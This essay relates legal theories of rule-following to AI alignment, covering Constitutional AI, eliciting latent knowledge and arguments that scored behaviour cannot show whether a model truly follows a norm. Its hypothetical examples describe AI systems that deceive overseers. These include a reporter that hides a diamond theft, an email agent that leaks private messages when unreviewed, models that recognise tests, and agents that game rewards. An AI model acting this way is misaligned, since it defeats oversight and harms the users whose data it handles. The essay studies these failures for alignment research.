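Caputo uses these legal theories to suggest changes to AI training. He compares Dworkin's method with Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and train a model to prefer outputs that follow them. Pretraining corresponds roughly to fitting precedents, because the model learns patterns from earlier writing. Training on the principles corresponds to justification. Caputo notes that the comparison with pretraining is loose, since a model in pretraining doesn't reject patterns for failing to express a principle of justice.

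Caputo finds two weaknesses in Constitutional AI that Dworkin's theory might help with. The first is that principles can conflict. He proposes adding higher-order principles to decide between them, for example that majority opinion should normally prevail but not when a minority's basic rights are at stake. The second is that principles can be vague. A model trained to do what is good for humanity will interpret that phrase using whatever it picked up in pretraining. Here Caputo recommends adding decided cases that show how people apply each principle.

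The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives cases an even larger role. He argues that lawyers reason mainly by analogy from decided cases and seldom need a general theory. People can agree that a decision is right while disagreeing about why, which he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". Some alignment researchers have drawn on this work. They start with a few cases, vary one feature that experts consider important, such as the age of someone using an internet service, and ask people what should happen in each version. If the answers change when the user becomes an adult, a model trained on them could learn that adulthood matters for that kind of question.

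Caputo objects that the experts have already decided which features to vary. In his alternative, members of the public choose the principles and a language model generates situations in which each principle might apply. People then judge which applications are right and explain why. When people who started from different principles reach the same decision, developers can treat that decision as a fixed point in training.

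An earlier paper, *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024), bases a similar proposal on Hart's idea that courts fill in a rule's meaning as they apply it. It also notes a practical problem with asking a language model for examples. The model may mostly produce typical ones, but the doubtful cases are the ones that need deciding.

Both papers leave the experiments to others. If the proposals work, they would give developers clearer standards and a record of people's reasons, but a developer could still train a model only to predict the resulting decisions. Cases also need interpretation because, as Sunstein accepts, any case resembles any other in countless ways. People who reason by analogy therefore already need some sense of which resemblances matter, as the boy in church did when his father took off his hat.

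### Proposals for AI that accepts the law

Other legal scholars want AI systems themselves to have something like the internal point of view. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially when the agents work for governments. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would probably do their employer more harm than good. Such a henchman resembles Holmes's bad man, except that it tries to avoid penalties for its employer rather than for itself.

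O'Keefe and colleagues think this difference matters in government. An official who abuses a prisoner can go to prison, and fear of this restrains some officials who have no respect for the law. An AI agent wouldn't share that fear. A president who wanted to become a dictator would currently need help from soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom would refuse. Replacing them with obedient AI agents would remove that obstacle. They accept that some people will always be bad, but see no need to build AI agents that way.

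*Superintelligence and Law* gives another reason for wanting the internal point of view. An agent that accepted the law as a standard might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. The article cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to make as much profit as it legally could. He expected it to find many new loopholes, some too complicated for people to notice. Penalties for breaking the law would do little to restrain an agent that technically complied with it.

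The article says it is an open question whether anyone can build an agent that accepts the law in this way. It also warns that AI agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a test without achieving what the test was meant to measure, and that they could do the same with a test for the internal point of view.

### The chess player and the baby

One objection to all these proposals is that a language model has no attitudes, so it can't accept a rule and can at most behave as if it did.

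O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many of the mental states relevant to law are plausibly functional. An intention, for example, may be largely a disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what would frustrate it. A system could have such a disposition whether or not it has feelings. They also think lawmakers can set the philosophical question aside and ask which way of treating AI agents best protects people. For that purpose, it would be enough if an agent reliably acted like someone who regards the law as binding.

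The objection also seems to assume that accepting a rule depends on what goes through someone's mind. In section 2, Hart warns against confusing whether a person applied a rule with what she was thinking before or while she acted. An experienced chess player moves a piece without thinking about the rules, and a baby might push the same piece to the same square. Unlike the baby, the player has followed the rules before and will do so again. If someone challenges her move, she will cite the rule that allows it. She objects when others break the rules and admits it when she breaks them herself. She could also have said beforehand which moves were allowed, if someone had asked.

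Most of these signs would be hard to look for in a reward model that only outputs a number, because it can't cite a rule or answer a challenge. Researchers could test a policy much more fully, most simply by checking whether it follows the rule. They could give it trial reports whose tables contradict the headline finding and see what it writes. Some should be reports where hurried raters would approve the wrong summary, since a model that follows the guideline and one that seeks approval would write much the same summaries of the others.

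Criticism is also fairly easy to test. Researchers could show the model its own summaries and other people's, without saying who wrote which, and ask it to find the mistakes. In a second round, they could reveal who wrote each one. If the model marks an unsupported claim as a mistake in someone else's summary but not in its own, it isn't treating the guideline as a standard for both.

Testers could check how a model responds to criticism by telling it that a summary is wrong. Half the time they would point to the table that proves the error, and half the time they would complain just as firmly about an accurate summary. Someone who accepts the guideline should correct the first summary and defend the second. A model that agrees with the complaint both times is responding to the complaint rather than the guideline.

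Justifications are weaker evidence. A model can learn from raters to give explanations that people like but that may have little to do with how it produced the answer. Hart imagined a society with a similar problem, where judges decide every case on a hunch and then pick a suitable rule from a catalogue to justify the decision. He called this "window dressing" and accepted that it sometimes succeeds, but he thought tests could sometimes detect it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest two further sources of evidence, the reasoning that some models write out before answering and research into models' internal workings. They caution that it is unclear how accurately the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

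Some researchers have begun to test models in these ways. Unlike people who study judges, they can present the same case a thousand times with small changes, and the model need not remember the earlier versions. But if a developer rewards a model for passing these tests during training, it might cite the guideline, admit its mistakes and reject baseless complaints because those responses earned approval. Its test results would then no longer show whether it accepted the guideline.

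## The view that predicting good judgments teaches the norm

Hart pointed out that anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict how a player will move a bishop. Optimists about training expect models to learn norms because knowing a norm similarly helps them predict judgments. Suppose a teacher marks thousands of sums as right or wrong, and a model learns to predict the marks. The model can't store a mark for every possible sum, and no surface feature of a sum predicts its mark as well as adding up the numbers does. A model that has learned to add can also check sums that are too long for the teacher.

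Raters mostly try to apply their guideline, and mostly succeed. The guideline therefore explains more of their verdicts than anything else, so training that favors simple explanations should teach the model the guideline and treat the raters' mistakes as noise. The optimist relies on this preference for simplicity, whereas Dworkin's judge would reject a principle because nobody could defend it.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes this hope and some of the evidence for it. Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters in small steps to reduce its errors, and networks trained this way tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. In some experiments, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's errors. But Harris and colleagues expect simple, consistent mistakes to survive, such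 as a habit of rewarding models for agreeing with the user.

### Two policies that give the same answers

In 2021 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center examined a simple version of the optimists' plan. A developer trains an AI system both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. The training questions are all ones that people can answer reliably. The developer hopes the system will keep answering honestly when people can't check its answers. For example, if it buys a stock because it predicts a merger, it would mention the merger when someone asks.

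What Christiano called the intended policy answers honestly, as best it can. Training might instead produce what he called the instrumental policy, which says whatever a human would say and gives good answers only where they reduce its training loss.

Suppose the owner of a bank account asks who sent her $1,000. If Alice sent it and the bank's records show that, both policies answer "Alice". Now suppose a thief has altered the records, and the system has information that exposes the change. The intended policy reports the thief, while the instrumental policy still answers "Alice" because a person reading the records would. The two policies give the same answer whenever the labelers are right, so adding more correct labels can't distinguish them.

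Changing the form of the labels doesn't help much either. If raters compare answers instead of writing their own, the instrumental policy gives whichever answer they would prefer.

Christiano had the impression that many machine learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment were counting on the intended policy, while many alignment researchers thought the approach was hopeless. He wanted to find the simplest case in which the approach would fail before deciding how hard the problem was.

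### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe such a case. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve. Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. They might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look good.

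To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to infer that the actions will interfere with the camera. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, because the prediction depends on it but doesn't show it. The problem of getting the system to report it is known as ELK. The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened.

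Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator looks up the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and answers with what a person would conclude from them. On the training scenes people reach the right conclusion, so the reporters agree. If the system later finds a way to fool people about a theft, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

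Better labels make simulation harder but don't rule it out. Suppose a person plans some tampering herself and then labels the scene, so the label is right even if the footage would fool everyone else. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would now make mistakes, but one that imitates an extremely thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would fail only later, when the system used a trick based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but Christiano and colleagues saw no guarantee that people would learn it as efficiently as the predictor had.

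"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. It claims only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, not that training usually produces simulators. It also limits the problem to questions with clear factual answers.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A policy that simulates raters can match their labels better than an honest policy does, but only when some labels are wrong and the simulator can predict those errors. Suppose raters mark 10,000 medical summaries as accurate or inaccurate, and 300 of their labels are wrong. In all 300 cases, the raters mark the summary accurate because they never open the trial's data tables, which contradict it. An honest policy, which says whether each summary really is accurate, disagrees with those 300 labels and matches the other 9,700, while the simulator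 matches all 10,000.

Now suppose the raters read the tables but click the wrong button 300 times at random. The summaries don't help predict when a rater will misclick, so the simulator's best guess is always the correct answer. It also misses 300 labels, and modeling the raters gives it no advantage. A model could memorize the 300 misclicks, but that wouldn't help it predict new labels.

The value of a predictable error can be put in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An honest policy that allows for a 3% error rate would give each of its answers a probability of 97%. Its average loss per label is

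−0.97 × log₂(0.97) − 0.03 × log₂(0.03) ≈ 0.194 bits

or about 1,944 bits for 10,000 labels. The simulator has the same loss if the errors are random and almost none if they follow a pattern it has learned.

A preference for simplicity can offset this advantage. One way to compare the policies is to add the loss to the number of bits it takes to write the policy down. Suppose that simulating the raters takes 5,000 bits more than answering honestly. With 10,000 labels, the honest policy is still ahead by about 3,000 bits. With 26,000 labels and the same error rate, the two are roughly even, and with 100,000 the simulator is ahead by more than 14,000. Collecting more labels of the same kind therefore makes simulation more attractive. (Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, though its tendency to fit simple patterns first may have a similar effect.)

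Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) warns that even one wrong label leaves "say what the questioner believes" as the only rule that fits every example. This would be decisive if training required a perfect fit, but by the measure above, one predictable error in 10,000 gives the simulator an advantage of only about 15 bits, which a small difference in simplicity could outweigh. Christiano and colleagues likewise thought that training could tolerate some errors if it favored the translator when labels were perfect.

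Many real errors are only partly predictable. Suppose the tables contradict 500 of the summaries and 60% of raters mark such summaries accurate, which again produces 300 wrong labels. A simulator that always sides with the majority fails to match the other 200 labels, so it still matches more labels than the honest policy. But if only 40% of raters made the mistake, the majority would be right, and the two policies would choose the same answers. So the optimist's premise that evaluators are mostly right has to hold for each kind of case a model can recognize. In the first example, raters were right 97% of the time overall but wrong in all the cases where the tables mattered.

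Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to remove such errors. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. They could also train an AI critic to point out how that person might be mistaken, and recheck the few labels that most strongly push the reporter toward simulation. A critic that mentioned the tables might persuade a rater to withhold her verdict, which would help because a missing label does less harm here than a wrong one.

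### Which policy is simpler

If the labels don't determine whether training produces an honest reporter, simplicity may. Simplicity seems at first to favor honesty, because a direct translator needs only to locate the relevant concepts in the predictor, while a human simulator needs a model of everything people believe about cameras, diamonds and thieves, and of how they draw conclusions. Developers could also train a reporter to answer a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator could then be very small, but the simulator would still need most of its model of people.

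However, translation gets harder as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones, while the model of people stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents a room as solid objects, then as molecules, then atoms, then fields. With each change, the translator needs more complicated rules to count the people in the room. Eventually, translating the predictor's concepts could take more bits than simulating a person. They accept that this example is unrealistic, but think existing networks are already complicated enough inside that translating them could be difficult.

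A capable model may also have learned to predict people before it sees a rater's verdict. Language models do so in pretraining, since most of the text they learn from is human writing. Astral Codex Ten gives a 2022 example in which a weaker language model, asked what happens if you break a mirror, answered that the mirror is broken, while a stronger one predicted seven years of bad luck, as people often write. The stronger model might still have called this a superstition if asked directly.

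Christiano illustrated the problem with invented figures. Suppose a model of the world, including the people in it, takes a trillion bits to specify. Translating its contents into honest answers takes another 10,000 bits, but looking up what it predicts a person would say takes only 1,000. Because the lookup takes 9,000 fewer bits, training that favors shorter descriptions would select it even if every label were correct.

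Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, questioned whether only the simulator could reuse the model of people. Such a model has to include a lot about what words mean, which would also help an honest policy put its answers into words. Hubinger thought this might plausibly cancel the simulator's advantage, but not if the model represented people neuron by neuron, because the meanings of words would then be hard to find. The honest policy might also copy people's mistakes along with their way of turning facts into words, and so give the same wrong answers as the simulator.

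Penalizing computing time may favor an honest translator over a simulator of human judgment. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a translator could reuse the result, while a simulator has to reproduce the reasoning behind a person's conclusion. Christiano and colleagues found this penalty harder to defeat than one on complexity. It could still fail if the training questions required so little human reasoning that simulating it took little computation.

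### Making honesty pay for itself

Earlier in 2021, Christiano proposed a three-step method for changing this balance. In the first step, a model learns to produce both an honest answer and a prediction of what a person would say. The two outputs share a world model that initially lacks an account of people. Training then adds that account, on the condition that the two outputs agree on a set of correctly labeled questions.

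Most possible accounts of people would fail this condition, because the people in them wouldn't use words the way the honest output does. The condition therefore supplies information about people that the model would otherwise have to store. In Christiano's figures, the two outputs together take 11,000 bits and the condition saves 10,000, leaving 1,000, the same as for simulation alone.

The second step is meant to give honesty an advantage. Developers add questions that a person working alone would get wrong, and label them using a more careful process that might involve several people, extra footage and help from AI. A model that simulates the lone person no longer fits the labels. It could simulate the careful process instead, but Christiano hoped this would be more complicated. If simulating that process took 2,000 bits, honesty would have a 1,000-bit advantage.

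In the third step, developers compare pairs of answers and train only on comparisons where people are confident. Christiano noted that some errors would do no harm. If everyone who watches a video overlooks a chair because something blocks the view, and the model fails to detect the chair too, the wrong label doesn't reward the model for simulating human judgments. Wrong labels are dangerous when the model can detect both the human error and its cause.

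Christiano called some of these assumptions heroic and expected few of the details to survive. Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with him, found serious problems with the first step. The savings in complexity come from a condition that doesn't count toward the model's own complexity, and a model can use that condition for other purposes. For instance, the condition could require the model's account of the world to predict one half of each training input from the other half. This might supply most of the information the model needs about the world, including how people use language. Requiring the two outputs to agree would then save almost nothing more, which would not be enough to offset the complexity that honesty adds.

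Hubinger tried to prevent this by requiring agreement on every possible input, not only on the training data. But nobody understands every possible question, so the rule needs an exception for questions people can't understand. Training could then fill the gap with people who understand nothing, a problem Hubinger called "rocks for brains". The exception would always apply, so the two outputs would never have to agree and the savings would disappear. Training could also fill the gap with people who never do anything hard to predict, such as choosing to live for a million years. Hubinger found a partial remedy for this last problem but considered the other two essentially fatal to the versions in which they arose.

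A reader commented below the post that "How many chairs are in this room?" has one honest answer, but "How should I go about designing a chair?" has many. Choosing among them depends on what the person asking cares about, so even an honest policy would need a detailed model of people. Christiano replied that developers could deal with usefulness separately, once they had a model that answered factual questions honestly. Hubinger expected that a policy that had learned to answer narrow questions honestly would also answer open ones honestly. The difficulty matters especially for norms such as "give a fair account of both sides", where deciding which facts matter is most of the task, and neither reply shows that a model would learn such a norm.

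### The research since 2021

In 2021, Christiano gave roughly even odds that ELK has a worst-case solution and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center ran a prize contest, which according to Longterm Wiki drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The center's *ELK prize results* describes one idea that compares two possible worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator would give the same answers in both worlds, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might respond to some other difference between the worlds and earn the reward without reporting the theft.

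Other groups have taken a more experimental approach. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, for example, describes a project to find out what information models contain when asking them isn't enough. The problem remains open, and in 2026 Anthropic used it as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise.

Harris and colleagues tested a way to use a model's ability to simulate evaluators. Their model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting it. In one version of the training, each prompt also stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When this version of the model was given a description it had never seen in training, of an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, it accepted wrong answers 22% of the time, compared with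 48% for a model trained without the descriptions.

The model had accepted 47% of wrong answers before any of this training, so ordinary training on the flawed rewards hadn't corrected the habit. The descriptions weren't reliable either, since the habit persisted in three of the nine training runs. One-digit sums are also easy for people to check, and a harder test would use questions whose answers the evaluators don't know.

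*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Optimists can accept that result because they expect training only to favor honest policies, not to guarantee them.

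## The view that scored behaviour cannot show which was learned

Even if training usually produces a policy that follows the norm, as optimists hope, a developer will want to know whether it did so in a particular model. The obvious evidence is how that model behaved in training and testing, but Baum and colleagues argue in *Norms at a Price* (September 2026) that this evidence can't settle the question.

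People who hold this view give the example of an AI agent that handles email and must never disclose the private content of messages. One version never does. Another obeys the rule while someone reviews its traffic, but after the review stops it forwards private messages when doing so would revive a stalled negotiation.

### Two policies with the same record

An episode is one run of the agent, such as a single negotiation, together with its setting. It is scored if the developer uses the agent's behavior in it to adjust the model, judge whether the model passed an evaluation, or decide whether to deploy the model. All other episodes, including most of an agent's work for customers, are unscored.

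A policy complies unconditionally if it follows the norm in every episode. It complies conditionally if it follows the norm only when it estimates that the episode is probably scored, and otherwise does whatever helps with its task. Any feature of the network that responds to signs of scoring counts as such an estimate, even if it involves no deliberate thought.

The indistinguishability claim is that training gives no basis for distinguishing a conditional policy from an unconditional one. The proof assumes that the conditional policy recognizes every scored episode and behaves exactly as the unconditional policy does in those episodes. Developers calculate the training loss from scored episodes alone, so the two policies have the same loss, and any adjustment based on it is the same for both. The policies differ only in unscored episodes, which don't affect the loss.

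Christiano's intended and instrumental policies also agree throughout training, but they give different answers to questions that people can't answer. The two email agents behave differently wherever nobody looks, even if anyone who looked would see the violation at once.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because using the data to train or evaluate the model makes those episodes scored. A developer could set traps that look like ordinary use but that testers secretly review. If a model forwards private mail in a trap, this shows that its compliance is conditional. If it doesn't, it may be following the norm against forwarding it, or it may have recognized the trap. If the developer trains on the traps, a conditional policy can fit them too, by responding to whatever still distinguishes them from real use.

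### What repeated patching selects for

Developers deploy a model, look for failures, add them to their tests and reward models, and train again. The second claim in *Norms at a Price* is that this cycle selects for policies in which no one detects a violation. Baum and colleagues borrow a comparison from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A sieve sorts balls by size, but if the small balls happen to be green, the ones that fall through will be green. Compliant policies may likewise pass testing, but testing sorts policies by whether anyone detects a violation.

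In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidate policies, 20 always comply with a norm, 60 break it in ways that reviewers usually notice, and 20 break it only where nobody notices. A round of testing removes nine in ten of the noticeable violators, leaving 20 compliant policies, 6 noticeable violators and 20 hidden violators. The shares of compliant policies and hidden violators each rise from 20% to about 43%. The testing helps, but further rounds of this kind can never raise the compliant share above half.

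Real training modifies one model instead of choosing among a hundred. Baum and colleagues think this makes the problem worse, since each patch can also teach a conditional policy another sign that it is being tested.

The selection in this example never favors hidden violators over compliant policies. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, a longer version of the argument from November 2026, claims that training sometimes does favor them. It separates scored episodes in which reviewers would notice a violation from those in which they would miss it. Suppose every legitimate way of closing a deal has failed, but the email agent could close it by paraphrasing a private message in a way reviewers would miss. The conditional policy closes the deal and earns a reward that the unconditional policy does not. If one scored episode in 100 is like this and a closed deal earns one point, the conditional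 policy averages 0.01 points more per episode.

That advantage grows with goal pressure, the paper's term for how strongly training rewards finishing a task over stopping or handing the decision back to a person. This claim is stronger than the one in September, and it depends on how often such episodes occur. A developer who also rewarded agents for reporting that they couldn't close a deal would shrink the advantage.

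### The price of a disclosure

Baum and colleagues hold that a reward can teach "do not do X" only as "doing X costs something if noticed". Suppose the email agent earns 10 points for closing a deal and loses 50 if a disclosure is noticed. An agent that maximizes its expected reward will disclose whenever the chance of detection is below 10/50, or 20%. If the deal is worth 60 points, it will disclose even when detection is certain.

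Someone who accepts a duty of confidence doesn't make this calculation. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* describes such norms as giving the value of the deal no weight as a reason to disclose. The duty can still give way to another norm, for example when a private message reveals a threat to somebody's safety, but not to the agent's own task.

Holmes's bad man, who treats a fine like a tax, would think that the penalty for breaking a rule fully describes the rule. Baum and colleagues accept the penalty as a description of the reward but not of the norm. They are therefore close to Hart on what a norm is and to Holmes on what a policy can learn from scores. Their conditional policy is also harder to control than the bad man. A court could deter him from a breach by setting damages higher than any profit he might make from it, but raising the penalty has no effect on the policy in an episode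 that it correctly identifies as unscored.

All this concerns the information the reward carries. The November paper accepts that something like a real prohibition might still form inside the network, but argues that the training objective does not select for it.

### Plus and quus

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem since Saul Kripke published *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* in 1982. The book presents, without endorsing, a skeptical argument drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. In that case she should have answered 5. Kripke calls the suggestion crazy, but it fits every sum she had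 done before.

The skeptic wants to know which fact about her makes 125 the right answer. She could say that she learned a general rule for adding, but the skeptic can reinterpret the words of that rule just as he reinterpreted "plus". She could also say that she is disposed to answer 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains why Kripke thought a disposition couldn't serve as a standard. Some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime, so she has no disposition to give their sum. People are also disposed to make mistakes. A man who regularly forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and he would be right if his dispositions determined what he meant by "plus". Even a perfect disposition would only determine what someone will answer, and the skeptic is asking what makes that answer the one she should give.

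Likewise, nothing in the medical raters' disposition to prefer the confident summary marks that choice as a mistake.

"Always comply" and "comply if scored" fit the same finite record, as plus and quus do. But Kripke's skeptic allows the woman perfect knowledge of her own past and asks what could make one answer correct. Baum and colleagues assume that the norm is clear and that a network either complies conditionally or doesn't, and they deny only that its scored behavior shows which.

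Kripke's Wittgenstein answers the skeptic by appealing to other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that we can judge that someone means green by "green" if she uses the word as we do. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, point out that this helps less with a language model. Other speakers keep correcting a person, whereas a test scores a model against a fixed set of past judgments.

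Barman and colleagues also tested models trained on addition. The models were almost perfect on sums of the lengths they had seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six methods for giving a model more suitable biases often helped, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. This counts against the optimist's example of a model that learns to add from a teacher's marks. But a model that gets long sums wrong has usually just failed at the task, whereas Baum and colleagues worry about a policy that remains competent when nobody is scoring it and uses its competence to get around the norm.

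### Whether the argument proves too much

Every learner draws conclusions that go beyond its data. If a finite record could never support a conclusion about new cases, nobody could trust a bridge or a vaccine. *The Kripkenstein Paradox* (Yablo, 2011) groups Kripke's puzzle with two others about extending a pattern. David Hume asked why the future should resemble the past, and Nelson Goodman asked which resemblances we should expect to continue. Goodman invented the word "grue", which in Warren's (2021) version describes an emerald that is either observed and green or unobserved and blue. Every observed emerald is both green and grue, yet nobody concludes that the unobserved ones are blue.

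Conditional compliance looks much like grue, with "scored" in place of "observed". Some writers accept the skepticism this seems to invite. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that nobody can know whether a language model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until the model misbehaves. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* rejects such general skepticism and says its own argument is narrower because it concerns one kind of episode that training by its nature can't sample.

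That isn't a sufficient answer, since nobody can observe an unobserved emerald either. A better answer starts from a popular response to Goodman, which Warren describes. An observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had looked at it, because looking at a stone doesn't change its color. A policy's behavior, however, depends on its input, which may include signs that someone is scoring the episode. This gives us a specific reason to doubt that a model would have complied without the scoring. Similarly, because drivers slow down for speed cameras, we can doubt that they stay slow further along the road without also doubting that unobserved emeralds are green.

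So the proof gives developers little reason to worry without evidence that models can recognize when they are being scored and might act on it.

### How much depends on inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit its data equally well. Baum and colleagues mention two biases that favor different policies, without saying which is stronger. A preference for simplicity favors the unconditional policy, which doesn't need to estimate whether anyone is scoring. A tendency to reuse what was learned in pretraining favors the conditional policy, because a pretrained model can already pick up cues about scoring from context.

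The philosopher David Lewis gave a version of the simplicity argument in reply to Kripke. He wrote that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", so addition is the more natural thing for someone to mean. Conditional compliance has the same defect. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. And even if Lewis is right about what people mean, gradient descent may not tend to produce the policies that people find natural.

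A developer can accept that scored behaviour does not show which policy a model learned and still be quite confident in the model. Suppose the developer has good reasons, independent of the training record, to think that an unconditional policy is 99 times as likely as a conditional one. Both policies would produce the same clean record, so the record does not change those odds. If the reasons supported only even odds, the record would not change those either. Under the indistinguishability claim, confidence has to come from something other than the record, but it need not be low.

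The November version is less neutral, arguing that inductive bias determines which policy is learned only when the candidates fit the data about equally well, and that the unconditional policy fits worse wherever a missed violation earns a reward. As with raters' predictable errors, a small recurring advantage could eventually outweigh a preference for simplicity.

Traps can provide some of the missing evidence, provided they sometimes work. Suppose each trap has a 10% chance of fooling a conditional policy, independently of the others. The policy would get through 50 traps with a probability of

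0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

so a developer who began with even odds could be more than 99% confident in a model that passed them all. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* objects that no test can check whether the model was fooled, and that fooling it will get harder as models improve. The traps might also share a telltale feature, in which case passing 50 would be little better than passing one. These are good reasons to distrust a particular set of traps. They don't justify the paper's claim that behavioral data provide "no estimate at all" of what a model does where violations go unnoticed.

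### When a model cannot tell

A policy that couldn't tell scored episodes from unscored ones couldn't treat them differently. Baum and colleagues accept this. Their proof would still hold, but they say it describes a safety problem only if deployment includes unscored episodes and the model can recognize them better than chance.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a similar indistinguishability result and then limits how far behavior can differ between testing and deployment. Let I be the amount of information that the model's observations carry about which of the two it is in, assuming that both are equally likely beforehand. The probability of any action can then differ between them by at most

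√(2I)

with I measured in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. If the observations reveal nothing, I is zero and the model must behave the same way in both. If I is 0.005, the probability that the email agent discloses a message can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

The observations include the task itself, so a model can behave differently without considering whether it is in a test. Santos-Grueiro imagines agents crossing a grid that contains lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent relies on the guardrails and makes mistakes without them. Another tries a risky shortcut when it sees that they are missing. Both agents pass the tests and go wrong in deployment.

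Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that the best model, given a transcript of each, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. But a model that can recognize tests can't necessarily recognize when its behaviour will be scored, because a developer may later train on records of ordinary use.

Developers could use that difference. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 negotiations, its developer records all of them in the same way, and reviewers later check 1,000 chosen at random. The agent cannot tell during a negotiation whether reviewers will check it. If the reviewers find no violations, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the negotiations, including the 99,000 that nobody scored, contained a violation that reviewers would have recognized.

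*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* replies that, under random audits, the agent can still weigh the penalty for breaking the norm against the gain. A 1% chance of losing 50 points is an average loss of half a point, and almost any deal is worth more than that. But an agent that reasoned this way would disclose often enough for the reviewers to catch it. Audits are less informative if reviewers can't recognize a violation or the agent can keep some of its actions out of the records. They are also weak evidence of how the agent would behave if a later deal were worth far more than any in the sample.

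### Giving the model the rule in writing

Developers also give models written norms, such as constitutions and specifications, and can change a model's behavior by editing the text without retraining it. Baum and colleagues argue that this doesn't make teaching norms independent of rewards, because the text is only an input and scored behavior still shapes how the policy responds to it. One policy might treat a specification as authoritative, while another uses it to predict what will earn a reward and follows it only when doing so would earn one. Both behave the same way in scored episodes. A model's written reasoning about the specification doesn't establish which policy it has, because the reasoning is also behavior that the developer may monitor and score.

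Kripke's skeptic would also say that writing the rule down doesn't help, but his reason is that he doubts the words have a definite meaning. A conditional policy may interpret the words correctly, just as Holmes's bad man can read a statute as well as anybody.

Developers can also train a model on documents that explain its norms. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* concedes that this training does not penalize violations, but argues that the documents are no more informative about unnoticed conduct than scored episodes are. That conclusion seems hasty, because a story can describe an assistant who keeps a secret when she knows that nobody will ever check, which a scored episode can't show. Experiments would need to test whether a model trained on the story would act like the assistant.

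Baum and colleagues think neither rewards nor written rules can provide enough assurance, so they conclude that, for some prohibitions, developers should make the forbidden option unavailable rather than rely on the model not to choose it.

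## What models that predict verdicts learn from them

Baum and colleagues focus on policies, which may behave differently when nobody is scoring them. A model that only predicts verdicts is easier to study. Researchers can delete a phrase from a case, see whether the prediction changes, and ask an expert whether the phrase should have mattered. They can then tell whether the model relies on the standard the judges applied or on the judges' mistakes and habits. The model may also rely on cues that didn't influence the judges but tend to accompany one outcome. Courts provide some of the best material for these tests because their rules and verdicts are both public.

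### Predicting decisions that courts have already made

By 2023, researchers had published more than 150 papers on predicting court decisions, and a few reported accuracy of 98% or 99%. Most of the models in these papers did not predict anything in the ordinary sense. In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022) distinguished three tasks that had all been called prediction. In outcome identification, a model finds the verdict in the full text of a judgment. In outcome-based categorization, it works from a published judgment with the verdict removed. In outcome forecasting, it uses documents that existed before the court decided. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) checked 171 papers and found only 12 with data suitable for forecasting.

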